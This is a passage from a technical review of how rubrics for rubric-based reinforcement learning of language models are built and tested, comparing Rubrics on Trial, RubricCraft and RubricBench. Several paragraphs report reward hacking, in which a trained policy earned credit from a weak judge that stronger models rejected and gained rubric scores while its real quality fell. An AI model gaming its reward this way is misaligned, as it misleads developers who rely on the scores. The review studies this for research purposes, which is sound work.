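Under the formula, the largest gains come from valuable criteria that the policy rarely meets. DR Tulu instead favours criteria that split the current responses evenly. The theorem assumes that training will succeed however rare the behaviour is at first, but under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a criterion that no sampled response meets.

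A second theorem assumes that training raises the policy's success rate to at least some fixed level, the same for both rubrics, instead of requiring the policy to meet the rubric every time. It also assumes that the original policy meets the new rubric no more often than the old one, and that the responses that meet the old rubric are at least as good as the original policy's average.

Both theorems assume that rewarded responses actually meet the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how far training can depart from this assumption. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. All three rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% later in training.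 With a more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The test also matches the theorem only loosely. $\Delta_c$ is an average over the policy's own responses, but the test uses a single pair written by another model, whose task is to make the first response as good as possible. The theorem connects only the first pair to training, so it gives no reason to require the second pair.

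The second pair can rule out criteria that the theorem would allow. If answers that reason in two steps are better on average, perhaps because many of the others give no reasons, then $\Delta_c$ is positive and requiring two steps raises the policy's average quality. But the requirement also reduces the probability of the good one-step answer to zero, and this narrowing doesn't show up as a loss in average quality.

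### Ranking responses the generator hasn't seen

The October version tests preference accuracy on nine sets of response pairs. Four cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding; four cover chat, mathematics, code and safety; and the last contains difficult chat questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash built the rubrics for the new method, and GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against them, with equal weight for every criterion.

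| How the rubric was written | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single pass from the prompt | 71.07 |
| Refined by comparing strong responses (Zhang and colleagues) | 76.01 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, without the second pair | 76.11 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, full method | 79.24 |

All the methods wrote their rubrics without access to the benchmark responses, so none could fit its criteria to the answers being ranked. With only the first pair, the new method works about as well as comparing strong responses. The second pair adds 3.1 points, so rejecting unnecessary criteria also makes the rubric better at ranking.

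Another experiment suggests this is because the second pair keeps out criteria that reward length or formatting. The researchers kept the better response concise and made the worse one longer or added headings and lists to it. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety, but the full method lost less than the version without the second pair and stayed ahead of it in every domain.

Part of the gain over a single pass also comes from rubrics that can serve as answer keys. The instructions for proposing criteria are to include the expected fact or result, as in "Selects (C) 29", so when a question has one right answer, the judge only has to look for it. This should help weaker judges most. On one benchmark of objectively checkable questions, the full method raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but only from 77.7% to 80.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.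 Six of the nine sets cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, so the average may overstate the benefit for open-ended tasks such as letters and advice.

The method also takes far more computation than a single pass. Each new criterion requires at least one proposal, four responses and four comparisons, plus checks on the responses. Accuracy largely levelled off in the later rounds, while the rubrics and the computation continued to grow.

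### Why trained generators did worse

Generators that other teams had trained on preference data, such as Rubric-RM, scored even lower than the single pass. This is consistent with Liu and Wang's suspicion that such generators inherit a bias from the responses their training rubrics were based on.

Size is a simpler explanation, since Rubric-RM has at most 8 billion parameters and a larger model wrote the single-pass rubrics. Between models of equal size, training seems to help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without further training averaged 57.7% accuracy when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, while Rubric-RM, trained from the same model, averaged 70.1%. But they trained the judge as well as the rubric generator, so better rubrics may not explain the whole difference.

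The test also used Rubric-RM's criteria without the judge they were designed for. That judge reads both responses together and can give an explicit requirement more weight than a matter of style. In this test, GPT-4.1-mini checked each criterion separately, and every criterion counted equally.

Accuracy can depend heavily on how the judge applies a rubric. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite apply them. Accuracy was 71.3% when the judge compared two responses and 42.1% when it scored each one alone. The researchers note that adding up yes/no verdicts often produces ties. *Rubrics on Trial* gives half credit for a tie, which should reduce this effect.

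The order also changed between the two versions of the paper. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the single-pass rubrics, a stronger Gemini model was the judge, and there were seven sets of responses:

| Generator | Average accuracy, July (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric-ARROW | 70.86 |
| Rubric-RM | 73.41 |
| Single pass from the prompt | 73.45 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.65 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 80.36 |

Rubric-ARM beat the single pass, Rubric-RM almost equalled it, and only Rubric-ARROW was clearly behind. Jiang and colleagues had first trained Rubric-ARROW on Rubric-RM's kind of rubric and then rewarded it for ranking the preferred response higher, so either step could have biased it. But Rubric-ARM, which did best of the three, was also rewarded for correct rankings.

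### Training a policy on the rubrics

The July version had no training results. The October version added results for three policies trained with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat queries, with eight responses per query. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the verdicts, and each rubric stayed fixed throughout. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The starting scores were calculated from the published final scores and percentage gains.

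| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BiGGen-Bench | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.8 | 47.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.9 | 58.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.4 | 57.9 |

The trained policy improved on every measure, but adjusting for length cut its AlpacaEval gain from 19.3 points to 9.5, so it probably writes longer answers. A rubric can encourage this even if no criterion mentions length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each one.

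The same policy's results on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, show a similar pattern. The last column averages five aspects of quality, including the two shown.

| Training rubric | Accuracy | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.4 | 13.9 | 29.0 |
| Single pass from the prompt | 22.7 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| Refined by comparing strong responses | 24.1 | 18.8 | 31.7 |
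| *Rubrics on Trial* | 22.9 | 19.3 | 31.8 |

Completeness rose by 5.4 points and accuracy by only 0.5. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more worrying imbalance in their own runs. Even with an accurate judge, the policy improved mainly in completeness, while its factual correctness, relevance and concision declined. Strong models rated the trained policy above the starting model when they graded with the rubric, but below it when they graded without the rubric.

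Testing the criteria clearly worked better than a single pass, which is the direction the theorem predicts. It beat Zhang and colleagues' method by 3.2 points in preference accuracy, but by only 0.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. For Qwen3-4B, the two methods were within about a point on the general benchmarks. Neither set of results includes a policy trained without the second pair, so we don't know whether protecting valid alternatives in the rubric led the policy to keep producing them.

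### One model in every role

Invented responses avoid one cause of narrowing, because the criteria no longer depend on what the policy writes. But in the main experiments DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the criteria, wrote and edited the responses, checked them and chose the winners, so a requirement it overlooks is never tested. DR Tulu's generator read the policy's actual responses and found some that answered a request for a literature survey with Python code, a failure that a model inventing its own bad answers would be unlikely to think of.

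The second pair has a similar limitation, because it protects only the alternatives that the model can produce. If the model doesn't produce the coffee invitation, its strongest note without a phone number may offer no way to reply. Adding a number would then improve the note, and the narrow criterion would pass both tests.

Hiding the criterion from the judge prevents it from rewarding a response just for meeting that criterion, but the judge still has the same knowledge and preferences as the writer. In the sodium bicarbonate question, suppose the model wrongly treats 150 mEq as the only safe dose. It will propose that dose, write a weak case for any other, and then prefer the response with 150. Comparing the responses in both orders removes the effect of their position but doesn't correct a mistake that the writer and judge share.

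A model may also be a poor judge of whether its own responses meet a criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference can significantly distort HealthBench scores, though the effect varied between model families and was comparatively small for criteria about following instructions. This bias matters less in the final comparison, where both responses come from the same model, than in the earlier check that an edit met or broke the criterion.

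Some judges often give the same verdict after such edits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the criterion fixed and reversed the relevant content of a response, which should have reversed the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, although some of the reversed responses or criteria may have been faulty. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash may do better.

Criteria from outside the model would make the check more reliable. *From Structure to Validity* also edits responses to break particular requirements, but it tests each edit against a full list of requirements written by experts. It keeps the edited response only if the intended verdicts change and the rest stay the same. Such a list could reveal whether an edit had removed a whole justification along with a second reasoning step, but most training prompts don't have one.

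Using several models would be cheaper. One model could propose the criteria, models from other families could write the strongest responses that break them, and another could judge. If many criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had accepted failed this second test, its rubrics would have been excluding good answers that it hadn't generated.

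## Comparing different attempts to find missing requirements: RubricCraft

*Rubrics on Trial* tests each proposed criterion on responses that a model invents. RubricCraft, which Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft released in October 2026, uses real attempts at the task. It is based on the premise, opposite to Liu and Wang's, that a rubric can look complete until someone grades several different attempts with it.

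Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, had seen something similar in people when they watched nine practitioners write criteria for a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, and some went back to alter earlier grades. They call this "criteria drift". RubricCraft tries to get the same benefit without a person by having models compare attempts.

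### One rubric, three attempts

In the paper's invented example, a user supplies a sales workbook and asks for a Total column on the Q3 sheet, with the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt writes a sum formula in each row. Another works out the same numbers and pastes them in as fixed values. A third writes the formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. With a plausible three-criterion rubric, the verdicts are:

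| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas, restyled header |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a Total column | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each total equals the sum of that row's months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No other sheet is modified | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The attempts with formulas and with pasted numbers get the same score, although only the formulas will update if someone corrects a monthly figure. If these attempts were a GRPO group and the judge failed the restyled header, the formulas and the pasted numbers would both get an advantage of +0.71. Adding a fourth criterion that requires live formulas, with all four weighted equally, would lower the advantage of the pasted numbers to −0.71.

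A generator might have produced that criterion without seeing any attempts. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, lists "embedded hardcodes", which are numbers typed in where a formula should refer to another cell, among ten common types of error. The example therefore shows how comparing attempts can reveal a missing criterion, but it doesn't show that the comparison was necessary to find it.

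### Four defects and the repair loop

RubricCraft looks for four kinds of defect in a rubric.

| Defect | How it shows up | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Attempts that do what the user asked fail the criterion | Rephrase the criterion |
| Incomplete | Attempts differ in a way that matters but no criterion covers | Add a criterion |
| Non-discriminative | Every attempt gets the same verdict | Merge or delete, if the task allows it |
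| Non-checkable | The judge can't base its verdict on evidence, so the verdict changes on regrading | Replace with something the judge can check |

The example rubric is incomplete because it ignores live formulas. Its third criterion is non-checkable because it leaves unclear whether restyling counts as modification. The other two criteria are non-discriminative on these attempts, but both should stay because a Total column with the wrong sums would be useless. This is in line with Hasanbeig and colleagues' warning about constant criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues, by contrast, think a rubric should leave out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, partly because each criterion costs money to grade and takes time to review. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing finished models but riskier for training.

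The system finds and repairs defects in a loop:

1. Solver agents attempt the task. Ideally they use different model families, reasoning budgets and tools, because attempts that are all good or all bad produce a table of constant rows.
2. A grader fills in the table of verdicts and cites evidence from the workbook for each one.
3. An analyzer compares the attempts, lists the defects and estimates how much each one affects the score. When many attempts fail a criterion, it re-examines the evidence to decide whether the fault lies with the attempts or the criterion.
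4. A fixer edits the affected criteria but keeps the total number of points the same.
5. The grader and analyzer check the new rubric. The loop ends when most attempts reveal no serious defect or the system runs out of rounds.

Reading the rubric alone can also reveal defects, but not reliably. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and labeled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of the rubric's content identified 75.0% of the defects, but it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which a developer wouldn't have.

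### Results on 259 spreadsheet tasks

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Spreadsheets are hard to grade because the median task in their study has 142 cells to get right and 6,374 to leave alone, and because two errors can cancel out so that the totals still look correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted 259 tasks. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a prompt-only rubric for each task from the instruction and the source workbook. It then graded every output from 0 to 4 with each rubric.

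The researchers checked the grades against the benchmark's golden workbooks, solutions prepared by finance professionals. They called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the golden workbook. They counted an output as accepted if it passed the benchmark's own checker, which requires every target cell to match and almost all other cells to stay unchanged.

| Grading error | RubricCraft (%) | Prompt-only (%) |
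|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed (of 312) | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| Accepted outputs failed (of 190) | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Unequal pairs tied or reversed (of 258) | 34.1 | 53.9 |

The last row covers pairs of outputs for the same task that differed by at least 5 points in the share of target cells they got right. All three differences are larger than chance would easily explain, and they aren't only due to RubricCraft's rubrics being stricter. When one output is nearly complete and the other is wrong, RubricCraft's rubrics score the nearly complete one higher 88.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the prompt-only rubrics.

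Yet the prompt-only rubrics cover more of the fixes that the benchmark requires, 57% against 46% for RubricCraft's. They are also almost five times as long, and they contradict 14.0% of the benchmark's detailed requirements, which include expected cell values, while RubricCraft's contradict 2.6%. So RubricCraft did better here because its rubrics contain fewer wrong requirements, even though they cover fewer of the required fixes.

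Its rubrics can also accept a valid alternative that an exact comparison rejects. In one task, the solver must audit a leveraged-buyout model for problems including "hardcoded values that should be formulas". The golden workbook has an interest rate of 0.053 typed into one cell. A solver replaced the number with a link to another sheet that calculates the same rate. The benchmark's checker counted this as an unwanted change, one of 46 that caused the output to fail. RubricCraft's rubric explicitly allows equivalent live links, and the output got full marks.

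### The generator had seen the solution

These results don't show that comparing attempts improves a rubric, because RubricCraft's generator also received a sample solution (the difference between the source workbook and the golden workbook), which the prompt-only generator did not. RubricCraft's generator also had a carefully designed prompt, while the other was told little more than to write a grading rubric.

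Having the solution gives RubricCraft a direct advantage in this test, because the golden workbook also determines which outputs count as wrong. A generator given the expected values is unlikely to write criteria that contradict them. The comparison is mainly between reference-conditioned and prompt-only rubrics.

The rubrics in the main comparison came from a loop in which GPT-5.6 Sol made only one attempt at a time. The analyzer could check that attempt against the rubric but had no other attempt to compare it with. It accepted about 80% of the initial rubrics without repair.

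The researchers also graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 of the tasks with four versions of the rubric, three times each. They report how many of its 105 wrong outputs passed:

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 47.3 |
| RubricCraft, before repair | 32.7 |
| RubricCraft, repaired with one attempt | 32.1 |
| RubricCraft, repaired with attempts from three models | 40.6 |

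The unrepaired rubric does as well as the one repaired with a single attempt, so the whole improvement over the prompt-only rubric comes from the generator's prompt and the solution it saw. None of the four versions separates these two causes by running the same generator with the same prompt but without the solution.

The file contents shown to the judge matter about as much as the rubric. The solvers' workbooks contained formulas but no stored results, so the researchers recalculated them in Excel before grading. When the judge read the original files instead, it passed 16 to 18 percentage points more of the wrong outputs using RubricCraft's rubrics. In one bond model, an error in the final payment produced a gain of $15,825 instead of the $825 in the golden workbook. The judge gave the model full marks from the formulas alone, but 2.7 out of 4 with the results visible.

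### What varied attempts added

The last version in the table tests the method's central idea by comparing outputs from all three solvers, starting from the same initial rubrics. This loop changed 29 of the 259 rubrics. The single-attempt loop changed 30, but only nine rubrics were changed by both. On 20 tasks, comparing the three outputs led to a repair although the single attempt had revealed no problem.

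These repairs recovered some missing requirements. On 27 repaired tasks with usable data, the rubrics covered 48.6% of the benchmark's required fixes, up from 38.5% before repair. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, ranging from about 4 to 18 points. When repairs were based on one attempt, coverage fell from 39.1% to 35.9% on the tasks they changed, which could be chance. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that differences between attempts help a model find what a rubric lacks. But the gain applies to only about one task in nine, so the effect on the whole set is small.

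Hasanbeig and colleagues then audited 19 of the 20 repairs that only the varied attempts had triggered. AI agents reviewed the cells where the solvers and the golden workbook disagreed, and judged 11 repairs to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. If improvements and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time.

Some of the regressions are evidence of narrowing. At least one repair removed a valid criterion because the system fitted the rubric to the attempts, and the rubric then accepted a mistake that all three solvers had made. The agents counted only four regressions in the 19 audited repairs, so this could have happened at most four times. But the agents may have the same blind spots as the solvers, in which case they would have approved other shared mistakes.

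After the repairs, GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs on the affected tasks passed 61% of the time, up from 11%. There were only 19 such outputs, but the nine or ten additional passes are enough to explain the entire rise from 32.7% to 40.6% in the table. These passes shouldn't all be counted as harm, because the audit also found that the golden workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so an output that looks wrong on those tasks may be right.

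### When every solver disagrees with the reference

A wrong reference and a mistake shared by all the solvers can produce the same row in the table of verdicts. Suppose the Q3 sheet has a column of refunds, which the totals should subtract. A criterion based on the golden workbook fails every attempt if the workbook subtracts the refunds and all three solvers forget to. It also fails every attempt if the solvers subtract them and the person who made the workbook forgot. The system should keep the criterion in the first case and change it in the second, but it can't distinguish the two from the verdicts alone.

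Wrong references were common in the audit partly because the system makes repairs where attempts conflict with the rubric, and a rubric based on a wrong solution will conflict with good attempts. So 11 out of 19 doesn't mean that more than half of the benchmark's solutions are wrong. Wrong references are also a different problem from overfitting to a correct reference.

To catch errors, two finance professionals who hadn't worked on a task solved it independently and compared their results with the golden workbook, according to *SpreadsheetBench 2*. These checks led to repairs on 96 of the 321 released tasks. But an average task involves changes to almost 600 cells across about 12 sheets, so some errors could still get through.

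How much should unanimous disagreement count against a reference? That depends on how often models make the same mistake. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the probability that $M$ models all give the same wrong answer:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. Three models with $a=0.8$, $\rho=0.5$ and $s=0.7$ all give the same wrong answer 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent.

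In this model, all three solvers are right 67% of the time. If 5% of references are wrong, independently of what the solvers find difficult, all three correctly contradict a wrong reference in 3.4% of cases (0.05 × 0.67). They agree on a wrong answer when the reference is correct in 2.9% of cases (0.95 × 0.030). So when all three agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is wrong only about 54% of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show why unanimous disagreement with a reference is a good reason to check it, though not to overrule it.

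How often models agree on a wrong answer varies by subject. In Liu's tests, four models almost never did so in competition mathematics, but they did on 3.0% of graduate science questions. When they were unanimous on those science questions, they were right only 76.9% of the time. Better solvers won't necessarily help, because Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

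Other researchers use disagreement only to decide what people should check. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, flagged 134 of 1,500 questions about images because every readable model answer was the same and differed from the official one. They call these "candidates" for human review, because two of their models, when both wrong, gave the same answer 64 to 74% of the time. The software company Shortcut used a similar signal on the earlier version of SpreadsheetBench. Human reviewers started with the tasks on which Shortcut's agent kept giving the same rejected result, and the full review changed 93 golden files (*SpreadsheetBench Verified*, 2025). RubricCraft could similarly send a criterion to an expert whenever every attempt fails it, instead of letting the fixer relax it.

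Shared mistakes would probably be a bigger problem in training than in grading. Hasanbeig and colleagues used RubricCraft only for grading, with solvers from two companies. A system such as DR Tulu compares several responses from one policy, which are more likely to contain the same errors. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Running the loop with outside solvers would reduce this problem but use many tokens. Even the version with single attempts used about 575,000 tokens per task, which would come to 11.5 billion for a training set of 20,000 prompts.

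Here, as in DR Tulu, comparison can't reveal a requirement that every attempt misses and no criterion mentions. A step in Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, might. A model writes a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and a reviewer that sees only the task and that response lists what is still missing. Adding this step raised the average correlation with expert rubrics slightly, from 0.388 to 0.395. A related step, in which a model writes deliberately bad responses whose flaws the rubric might overlook, had already raised it from 0.362 to 0.388. Neither step needs attempts that differ, but the model's own blind spots limit both, as they do in *Rubrics on Trial*.

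## Which reading of an unclear instruction the rubric fixes

When an instruction has more than one reasonable reading, the rubric writer has to pick one or allow for several, and the reward then teaches that choice to the policy. One example is the question that ReVeR and Rubric-ARM graded differently, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the rubric benchmark that the question comes from, includes one rubric for it written by people and one written by a model.

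The human rubric requires a response to identify the interest rate and compounding frequency as missing, ask the user for them, and avoid calculating a figure from guesses. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the response assumes. A response that asks for the rate therefore scores higher under the human rubric, and lower under the model's, than one that assumes 3%.

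The annotators, the model and ReVeR's generator each set a different requirement from the nine-word instruction alone, without seeing any responses. The generator's rubric accepted either a question or a stated assumption.

The human rubric may not be the right one. Aich and colleagues list several ways a rubric can misrepresent a task, including assuming context that the prompt doesn't give and requiring one method when others would do. The model's rubric has the first fault, but the human rubric arguably has the second, because it would penalize a response such as "at 3% you would have about $291,000, but tell me your rate and I'll redo it", which many users would prefer to a bare question. It also assumes that the user is asking about interest. If the user meant putting aside 120,000 every year, the total without interest would be 3.6 million.

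### The gap between human and model rubrics

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, taken from existing collections. Its designers kept pairs that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long or looks more polished. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no questions.

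The researchers then had language models choose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
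| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The difference was 31 points for human evaluators, who chose correctly on 92% of a sample of 100 pairs with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini.

These figures cover all faults, not only misread instructions, and the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary prompts because the pairs were selected for difficulty. Newer models may also write better rubrics. But some of the largest differences concern what a good response should attempt. On safety prompts, accuracy was between 25% and 39% with model-written rubrics and between 89% and 95% with human ones, which often required a refusal. In another example, a user wants Java code that converts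 database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires the response to admit that this is unrealistic and say which cases it covers. The model's rubric takes "all the cases" literally and requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

Sampling more rubrics from the same instruction didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of rubrics rose from 4 to 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. A generator that misreads an instruction may well misread it the same way each time.

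### Seven responses that assume and one that asks

Suppose a policy answers the savings question eight times. Seven responses assume an interest rate and calculate a figure, and one asks for the rate. The rubric has one criterion, worth 1 if met and 0 if not.

If the criterion rewards asking, the mean reward is 1/8. Before scaling by the standard deviation, the response that asks has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = +7/8, and each of the others has −1/8. If the criterion rewards calculating, the mean is 7/8, so the response that asks gets 0 − 7/8 = −7/8 and each of the others gets +1/8. The same responses can therefore train the policy to ask more often or less often, depending on the rubric.

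Suppose that the rubric rewards calculating. Each update that includes a question makes questions less likely, so they appear in fewer of the later groups:

| Chance that a response asks | Groups of eight with at least one question |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 66% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

When all eight responses calculate, they get the same reward and this criterion has no effect. The pressure against asking therefore weakens as questions become rare, and asking may never disappear completely, but nothing in this rubric makes it more common again.

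Now suppose the chance that a response asks for the rate has fallen to 1%, and the developer has a generator write a new rubric from eight fresh responses. In 92% of cases, none of the eight asks. They may differ in the rate they assume, how often they compound the interest or how clearly they show their working, so the generator would write criteria about those differences and none about asking for the rate.

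A developer who noticed the problem could add a criterion that rewards asking for clarification. If the model had a 1% chance of asking in each response, 92% of groups of eight would at first contain no clarifying question to reward, but any that did appear would get a large advantage. DR Tulu's main run went through its prompts 14.5 times with eight responses each time, or about 116 responses per prompt. If the rate of asking stayed at 1%, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of those responses asked, and at a rate of 0.1% the chance would be 11%. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree and is easier to reverse early.

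Conversely, a rubric that always rewards asking for clarification could produce a policy that never offers a rough figure, even to a user who wants one.

### When the rubric accepts both readings

Accepting both readings, as ReVeR's rubric does, avoids penalizing a reasonable response. But training can still favour one reading. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse what GRPO does when several answers are equally correct. For two correct answers with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio after one update is

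$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the effective learning rate, $A^{+}$ is the advantage that all correct answers share and $K$ is the number of responses in the group. If $\pi_1$ is larger, the ratio grows. Each correct response gets the same encouragement, but the more common answer appears more often and so gets more of it in total. An answer whose probability is far below $1/K$ rarely appears at all, and it gradually loses ground to the others. With eight responses, $1/K$ is 12.5%, which is where asking starts in the example.

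They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the first samples grew until one answer dominated. Their analysis leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would slow the process.

A rubric can also favour one reading indirectly. Suppose it accepts both questions and calculations but requires any arithmetic to be correct, and three of the seven calculations contain a mistake. The mean reward is then 5/8, so the question gets an advantage of +3/8, while the seven calculations average about −0.05. The policy could learn to ask questions just because they can't contain arithmetic errors.

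### Which parts of this researchers have measured

In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of equally correct answers directly, though on tasks with exact checkers instead of rubrics. They built problems with several distinct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program, and measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning reduced this diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of task. Out of 128 Python problems, the number the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 after training with one variant of GRPO.

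Strong models' responses may vary little even before further training. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even 512 attempts at a problem missed many valid solutions. If strong models vary as little in how they read instructions, several responses from one model may give a generator only one reading.

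*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning could reduce a model's refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. This is the closest evidence on asking for missing information, and it suggests that a policy can keep the habit of asking about a missing interest rate if other training prompts reward similar behaviour, even when the rubric for this prompt doesn't.

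Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, can also make the model more likely to guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed a model called Tülu through its training and found that it became worse at declining to answer after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. When questions lacked context, however, its ability to decline had already dropped sharply during supervised training. A policy may therefore prefer guessing before it is trained with any rubric.

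Other rewards make models guess less often. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), GRPO with a reward that discourages redundant reasoning had this effect. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to seek clarification asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and its choice of whether to ask was right 83.95% of the time across vague and clear instructions. Methods that asked questions at similar rates differed considerably in how often this choice was right, so rewarding questions on vague prompts alone may not teach a policy when to ask.

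A rubric fixes a reading only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations while leaving the responses unchanged. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed for only 16.8% of responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a LLaMA model. A judge that overlooks such reversals might keep rewarding calculations after a developer rewrites the rubric to reward questions.

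None of these experiments covers the whole sequence. Researchers have separately measured the differences between rubrics and the loss of variety in training. The claim that a rubric with one reading would remove the other from the policy's responses is an inference, and so is the further claim that a later rubric written from those responses would miss it. To test both, researchers could train two copies of a policy on the same unclear instructions, one with rubrics that reward asking and the other with rubrics that reward calculating. At intervals, they would count the readings in each copy's responses and have a generator write new rubrics from those responses.

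Several methods might prevent the loss. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution the policy has found and keep training on all of them equally, which improved both accuracy and diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability, so rare outcomes count for more. In one of its tests, ordinary GRPO found two good outcomes early but ended up producing one of them almost exclusively, while the adjusted version kept producing both. To use either method for unclear instructions, a developer would need to identify which reading each response follows and decide which readings are acceptable.

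### Where the reading comes from

A prompt-only rubric contains the generator's guess about what an unclear instruction means. The guess doesn't depend on the policy's current responses, but it may match them because language models tend to fill gaps in similar ways. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of unclear coding requests, found that the most common failure in single-turn tasks was to proceed silently on a likely assumption, such as taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing data. A generator that made the same assumption would write criteria based on it.

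A reference-conditioned rubric tends to adopt the choice made by the reference's author. If the author asked for the interest rate, the rubric will probably require responses to ask for it too. If the author assumed 3%, the rubric may require the figure of $291,000, which would fail both a response that asks for the rate and one that calculates correctly at 5%. An author who is an experienced adviser may know better than a model what people usually mean by this question. But the reference doesn't show whether its author considered any other reading. The evidence here is indirect, because it comes from the sodium bicarbonate rubric, which turned one author's dose into a requirement for a question that was not ambiguous in this way.

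With sampled responses, the generator can choose among the readings that appear in them. In the invented group, the one response that asks a question might alert the generator to the missing rate. The generator still has to decide whether that response identified a problem the others missed or simply failed to answer. A generator that treats the majority as normal would decide that it failed to answer.

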